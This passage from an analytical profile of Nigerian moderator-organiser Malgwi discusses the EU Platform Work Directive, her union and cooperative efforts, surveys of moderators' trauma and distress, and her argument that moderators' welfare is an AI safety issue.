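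TIME later wrote that she had "helped influence laws outside of Africa", citing the Platform Work Directive, which the Parliament passed two months after she spoke. The dates make it unlikely that she had much influence on the law. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, and negotiators agreed the final text on 8 February 2024. Member states approved it on 11 March, and the Parliament passed it on 24 April by 554 votes to 56. Even if Malgwi spoke in the first days of February, more than two years of drafting and negotiation were almost over. She could have strengthened some members' support, but the majority was too large to have depended on one speaker.

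TIME also wrote that the directive would regularise the status of content moderators in the EU, but this is doubtful for those who work for outsourcing firms. The law covers people whose work is organised by a "digital labour platform", and mainly creates a presumption that they are employees if the platform directs and controls them. This helps a driver whom an app treats as self-employed. A moderator with an employment contract from an outsourcing firm already has employee status but lacks a claim against the platform whose posts she reviews.

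The directive protects people who work for a labour platform through an intermediary, but Facebook is probably not such a platform because it does not sell its users the labour of its moderators. An outsourcing firm might qualify, since it organises paid work at a client's request and manages it with software. Its moderators could then benefit from the directive's limits on automated monitoring. Moderators in Nairobi would not be covered, because the directive applies only to work done inside the EU. Malgwi accepts that she will not benefit directly and hopes the directive will have effects elsewhere.

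### Organising in Nigeria

Malgwi went on to lead the union's Nigerian chapter. She sees her main task as making sure young people know their rights before they sign up to work for technology companies. This priority follows fairly directly from her own recruitment. She also told TIME that Meta and others were looking for contractors outside Kenya because of the lawsuits. If so, a union confined to Nairobi would lose members whenever the work moved, and workers in the next country would have to organise from scratch.

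Malgwi's role is better documented than the chapter. TIME's profile does not say when she returned to Nigeria, when the chapter was founded, how many members it has or what its legal status is. Registration in Kenya would not give a union bargaining rights in Nigeria. On this evidence, the chapter is an education and advocacy effort, and its effect is hard to measure. Malgwi said in 2024 that workers' fear of losing their jobs for raising concerns was "beginning to diminish". She is well placed to notice such a change, but she was describing her own team's success.

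Her TIME and BBC honours came in the same year. TIME had already put Richard Mathenge, another organiser of the Nairobi union, on its AI list in 2023.

Malgwi continued to speak about conditions in Kenya. In March 2025 Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian who moderated TikTok content for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, died in Nairobi. A neighbour found her body, and her family learned of her death a day later. Malgwi, a friend of hers, said more than 100 Nigerians at Teleperformance had gone two years without work permits and so could not travel home, although the company owed them a return ticket every year. Her remarks appear in Value The Markets' *Kenya-based content moderators mourn Nigerian colleague who 'was desperate to go home'*. Moderators at a vigil said poor working conditions may have contributed to the death, but this is not a medical finding.

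Malgwi did not work for Teleperformance, so her figure presumably came from people who did. The company's permit applications would show whether the figure is right and who was at fault. In the Facebook case, Meta's lawyer argued that only the immigration department can issue permits. Teleperformance could say the same if it had applied on time, but it would still have to explain why it kept people at work for two years without papers. Malgwi's complaint closely resembles one in the 2023 petition, in which refugees accused Sama of letting their immigration documents expire. In both cases the moderators depended on their employer for their pay and their right to stay in Kenya, which makes it riskier to complain or join a union.

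## Research, a workers' cooperative and her argument about AI safety

Malgwi's research is directly relevant to how ill the moderators were and why, questions that the Court of Appeal left open in 2024. In April 2026 she wrote that she wants clinical measurements as "hard data" for changing labour law.

In December 2024 she told readers of the Platform Cooperativism Consortium that money problems and her own mental health had forced her to drop out of her doctorate. By 2026 she was a doctoral student again, at Pan African Christian University in Kenya. It is unclear from published accounts whether she returned to her old programme or began a new one. She also founded the Digital Rights and Mental Health Initiative, a non-profit that works on online privacy, digital addiction and cyberbullying, according to her Wikipedia biography. These problems affect internet users in general, so the organisation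 does not serve only moderators.

Her 2025 proposal, *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, is for moderators, annotators and labellers. Malgwi based it partly on interviews with former colleagues. One moderator, whom she calls Yaro, told her "I was no longer a person", according to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*. She dismisses the companies' "resilience training" as cursory and asks Meta and other platforms to pay for something better.

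The proposal includes group sessions led by moderators, according to Abdelkadir and colleagues. A conference abstract by Malgwi, in *From Silicon Scars to Solidarity*, describes a pilot "Collective Care Program" that combines clinical treatment with campaigning for platform accountability and workplace reforms that take account of gender. Moderators told Abdelkadir's team that what they said to company counsellors reached their managers, a problem that moderator-led sessions would avoid. But one moderator described a therapist who made the trauma worse by asking for details of an image. Untrained group leaders could easily do the same, so a clinician would need to supervise them. Malgwi has published no results from the pilot, and in April 2026 she still described a platform for peer and professional support as a goal.

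Her current research is for a 2026–2027 fellowship at the Institute for the Cooperative Digital Economy. She plans to measure PTSD, burnout and secondary traumatic stress with standard tests, and to interview moderators about how gender and culture affect their experience. Her case studies will be the moderators' union and a cooperative, according to her platform.coop biography. Malgwi helped to found the cooperative and is one of the union's leaders, so she will have access that few outsiders could get, but will also be assessing her own projects.

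### What "algorithmic trauma" adds

Vicarious trauma is lasting psychological change from repeated exposure to other people's suffering. Malgwi saw it in her colleagues at Sama. They became hypervigilant, so a crowded shopping centre looked like a place where violence might break out. They went numb to the images and later to joy and intimacy. The images came back in dreams or during family dinners.

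Malgwi uses "algorithmic trauma" for chronic harm from distressing material that automated systems deliver and pace. She argues that traditional frameworks often focus on a single shocking event, while moderation is "a slow-motion injury sustained through a screen". Existing concepts already cover repetition and screens, so these features do not by themselves justify a new term. Psychologists developed the idea of vicarious trauma for therapists who listened to clients' stories for years, and the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes repeated exposure through a screen as a possible cause of PTSD when it is part of a person's job.

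The older idea does leave out the pressure of the queue. A therapist can space out the hardest clients, but a moderator cannot choose her next ticket, and software times her response. A TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues about finishing an hour's 20 reported videos and then having to keep refreshing an empty queue, because managers sent letters to anyone who used the system too little. Such monitoring is stressful even when nothing disturbing is on the screen. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, also concludes that real-time monitoring of keystrokes, errors and productivity adds to data workers' stress.

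However, stress from monitoring is not the same as trauma. To show that algorithms make the trauma worse, researchers would have to compare people who view similar material at different speeds, or with different amounts of control over it. Abdelkadir's survey asked how often moderators saw distressing content but did not measure the pace of their work. For now, algorithmic trauma is more convincing as a claim about what causes the injury than as a separate illness. Malgwi's abstract calls it a "workplace hazard", which fits that reading. Therapy can treat an injury, but removing a hazard means changing the software or the targets. Moderators in the survey suggested sorting queues by type of content and warning people about what they were about to see.

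### The evidence of harm

For her conference study, Malgwi interviewed nine moderators from TikTok and Meta and tested them for PTSD, anxiety and depression. All nine had symptoms of PTSD or anxiety that persisted after they left the job. The abstract does not explain how she chose the nine or how severe their symptoms were. Even in a random sample, nine out of nine would be compatible with a true rate as low as about two-thirds. The study therefore shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

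The study she co-wrote with Abdelkadir and colleagues is much larger, with a survey of 134 moderators from 12 countries and interviews with 15 of them. Respondents completed CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten items about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. The average score was 21.9, compared with about 10 in the general population. About 55% of respondents were in the two highest categories.

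The paper reports that 78% of Meta moderators and 47% of TikTok moderators were in these categories. But the TikTok figure covers only people who had left the job, as the paper's own numbers show:

| Group | Respondents | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 38 (78%) |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 16 (47%) |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 14 (32%) |
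| All respondents, including 7 from other platforms | 134 | 74 (55%) |

Among all TikTok respondents, the figure is 30 out of 78, or 38%. The team did not recruit current Meta moderators because it feared that their employer was watching them closely. Comparing all Meta respondents with all TikTok respondents therefore mixes the effect of the platform with the effect of having left the job.

Comparing only former moderators removes that problem and still leaves a large gap, 78% against 47%. But most of the Meta group had stopped work in 2023 and most of the TikTok group in 2024 or 2025, and many of the Meta group had probably been through the redundancies and the lawsuit. After adjusting for other factors, the team found no significant difference between the platforms. One of those factors was the use of drugs or medication to cope, which may result from distress. Adjusting for it could hide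 a real difference, so the study does not show whether Facebook work was worse.

Former TikTok moderators were also more distressed than current ones, with average scores of 21.1 and 17.2. The team takes this as a sign of long-term harm. It could also mean that the most distressed moderators leave first, or that losing a job causes distress. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not. Only a study that follows the same people over time could separate these explanations.

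The comparison with other regions has a similar weakness. Abdelkadir's team took the figure for those regions from a separate survey of 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas, whose average score was 10.7. The two surveys recruited people differently, and most of the African respondents had left the job. Even so, current TikTok moderators, the least distressed group in the African survey, scored more than six points above the other survey's average. Differences in recruitment would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

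The team recruited through moderators' online groups, with help from people active in them. Those groups may attract workers with more severe problems or stronger complaints. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, which Malgwi also co-wrote, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) relied on the union to distribute a questionnaire. Of the 63 people who answered its question about difficulties at work, 54 reported high emotional stress. Pidoux and colleagues say their 81 respondents are not a representative sample. Since 48 of them had worked for Sama, the survey probably reached some of the same people as Abdelkadir's and adds little independent confirmation.

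Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a December 2024 Guardian article about a medical report in Kenya that recorded diagnoses of severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators. These clinical diagnoses support the health claims much more strongly than the single report of insomnia that Sama's lawyer had described to the Court of Appeal. A court would still have to decide how much of the illness came from the work.

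### The Gammayyar cooperative

Malgwi turned to cooperatives after difficulties with the union. In her December 2024 essay, she writes that technology companies and governments claim unions will scare off investors, and that older workers' associations often do not understand platform work. She also spoke at a conference on cooperatives in Mombasa, Kenya. A moderators' cooperative was still an idea at the time, and Trebor Scholz, the consortium's founding director, listed it among businesses that "should exist" (Scholz, in *Can co-ops address AI labour inequities in East Africa?*).

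By April 2026 Malgwi had co-founded the Gammayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative, or GTechCoop. Her conference abstract, which spells the name "Gamayyar", describes it as Nigeria's first tech workers' cooperative. Members of a worker cooperative own the business, so they set their own hours and pay and bargain with clients, whereas a union bargains with an employer for its members. Cooperative members do not need an employer to recognise them, but they lose money if no client hires them. Malgwi promises that members will govern the cooperative, pay will reflect the risks of the work, and mental health protection will be a basic operating requirement.

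Malgwi concedes that clients tend to choose the cheapest supplier and that worker-led cooperatives often lack capital and market access. Scholz adds that a moderators' cooperative would have to organise isolated workers, compete with firms such as Sama that present themselves as ethical, and keep clients' data secure. Malgwi also says many workers fear they would lose their jobs if they joined a cooperative, which already made it hard to recruit for the union.

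Price would probably be the hardest of these problems. If the cooperative limited each member to four hours of reviewing a day instead of eight, without cutting daily pay, each person would review 288 items instead of 576 at Facebook's target of 50 seconds per item. Each decision would then cost twice as much in wages, unless members did other paid work in the remaining hours. That would still be far cheaper than in the United States, where moderators earned several times as much as Sama's. But a platform looking for Hausa reviewers would compare the cooperative's price with those of other African contractors. If the platform insisted on the usual targets, members would still have to watch the same videos at the same speed, even though they owned the business.

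There is little evidence that the cooperative is operating. Malgwi writes in her abstract that it "bypasses platforms to pool mental healthcare", which suggests that members may already share some services. But in April 2026 she was still asking for money, clients and legal help to make it "viable". She named no customer or contract and did not say how many members it had.

### Does moderators' welfare belong to AI safety?

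In the same April 2026 essay, Malgwi argues that moderators' welfare is an "ethical AI issue" as well as a matter of labour and health. Her argument has four steps:

1. Online and AI safety depends on human reviewers.
2. The work, as companies now organise it, injures them.
3. Injured reviewers make worse decisions.
4. Safety obtained this way is exploitative.

The first three steps lead to the practical conclusion that neglecting moderators makes platforms less safe for users. The fourth is a moral claim about how companies treat workers. It does not depend on the third, because injuring moderators could be wrong even if they still made perfect decisions.

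#### Dependence on human reviewers

Malgwi's case is strongest for social media, where moderators make decisions and also produce the examples that train detection software. Kenyan workers at Sama also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, which wanted to make ChatGPT safer. In an article about these workers, Okinyi, Malgwi and colleagues say that tools like ChatGPT "would not exist without African data workers". That is too strong, because a company could have built a chatbot with poorer filters or hired labellers elsewhere. AI safety also includes research on keeping very capable AI systems under human control, much of which does not depend on content moderators.

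The obvious objection is that moderation is being automated. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it moved work to AI and to other offices. Sama's 1,108 redundancies in April 2026 are weaker evidence. Heyworth calls these workers content moderators in *Wellbeing in Crisis*, but Sama had given up moderation three years earlier, and the end of a contract does not show that software replaced anyone. Some moderators told Abdelkadir's team that AI could not do the whole job, but AI has improved quickly, so their doubts are weak evidence of what it can do now.

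Malgwi expects demand for human reviewers to grow. Each post may need fewer people, but software still has to learn about new kinds of abuse and languages with few examples, and someone may have to view disturbing material to train it. Currier (2026) cites a Guardian report from February 2026 about women in India who watch hours of abusive content to train AI. Automation could therefore move some of the harm from moderation to data labelling. It could also reduce the harm, because software can remove the most obvious graphic material before anyone sees it, as some moderators want. Even if platforms eventually need no reviewers, they will have benefited from the people whose decisions trained the software.

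#### Injury from the work

Despite the problems with sampling, the evidence that many moderators are ill is strong. It is harder to show how much of the illness comes from the way companies organise the work. In Abdelkadir's survey, moderators who were exposed to disturbing material more often had more distress, which suggests that the material itself does harm and that even a good employer could not remove all of the risk.

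But differences in working conditions suggest that employers could prevent some of the trauma. Moderators whom platforms employ directly in Britain and the United States generally have good mental health support whenever they need it, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), while workers at some contractors described theirs as inadequate. One TikTok moderator in Abdelkadir's study calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day on a shift of more than 200. A company could fix that by hiring more therapists, without waiting for research to establish exactly how the trauma arises.

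#### Worse decisions

Malgwi says that moderators become less accurate when they are burnt out or traumatised, so more hate speech gets through and platforms silence legitimate political speech. She offers no data for this, and neither of the surveys she co-wrote measured accuracy. The nearest support is from University of Queensland researchers (2025), who concluded that harsh employment conditions "shape the outcomes" of moderators' work. Those conditions could include time pressure and poor training, which would lower accuracy even among healthy moderators.

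The claim is still plausible. A hypervigilant moderator might see threats in harmless posts, and a numb one might overlook real threats. Malgwi calls the numbness "The Normalized Nightmare", because moderators describe horrific videos as if they were spreadsheet errors. But she also says this detachment helps them get through a shift, so it might make some of them more consistent. Experience should also improve their judgement.

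Companies could test the claim by comparing moderators' accuracy scores with regular health assessments by independent clinicians. They would need to account for speed and type of content, and include people who left or lost their jobs because of low scores, since otherwise the data would cover only those who coped well. A quality analyst with the same symptoms might also make the same mistakes, so someone from outside would need to check a sample of decisions.

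Protecting moderators can also make them less accurate. One former TikTok moderator said that a tool for greying out parts of images made violations easy to miss. Users' and workers' interests then conflict, at least until someone designs a better tool. This is a reason not to base the case for moderators' welfare on accuracy alone. Another is that an argument from accuracy gives a platform no reason to help traumatised reviewers if they are as accurate as healthy ones.

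#### Two meanings of "safe"

If companies build AI safety on the psychological destruction of workers, Malgwi writes, "that AI is not 'safe'; it is exploitative". A critic could reply that she has changed the meaning of "safe", since platforms usually use it to mean protecting users from harmful content and she uses it to mean protecting workers from injury. An AI system can be safe for its users even if workers were injured making it, but that does not excuse the injuries.

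Her best answer is that moderation is more like maintaining the bridge than building it. Platforms need reviewers every day, so their injuries continue as long as the service runs. An honest assessment of the service's safety should count everyone it regularly harms. A company can say that its product is safe for users, but it should not call the whole system safe without counting its reviewers.

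Whether content moderation is exploitative depends mainly on what recruits knew and how companies treated them. Injury alone does not make a job exploitative. Firefighters also risk their health to protect others, and most people do not regard them as exploited if they understand the danger and receive proper training, pay and care. Malgwi acknowledges that moderation is among the few well-paid office jobs open to young graduates in many African technology markets, and a defender of outsourcing could argue that it leaves them better off. Even when a job is the best people could get, an employer can take unfair advantage of their lack of choice, for example by hiding the risks or refusing treatment. This view of exploitation leaves room for reform, which most moderators want. According to Pidoux and colleagues, data workers object to their conditions, not to the work itself.
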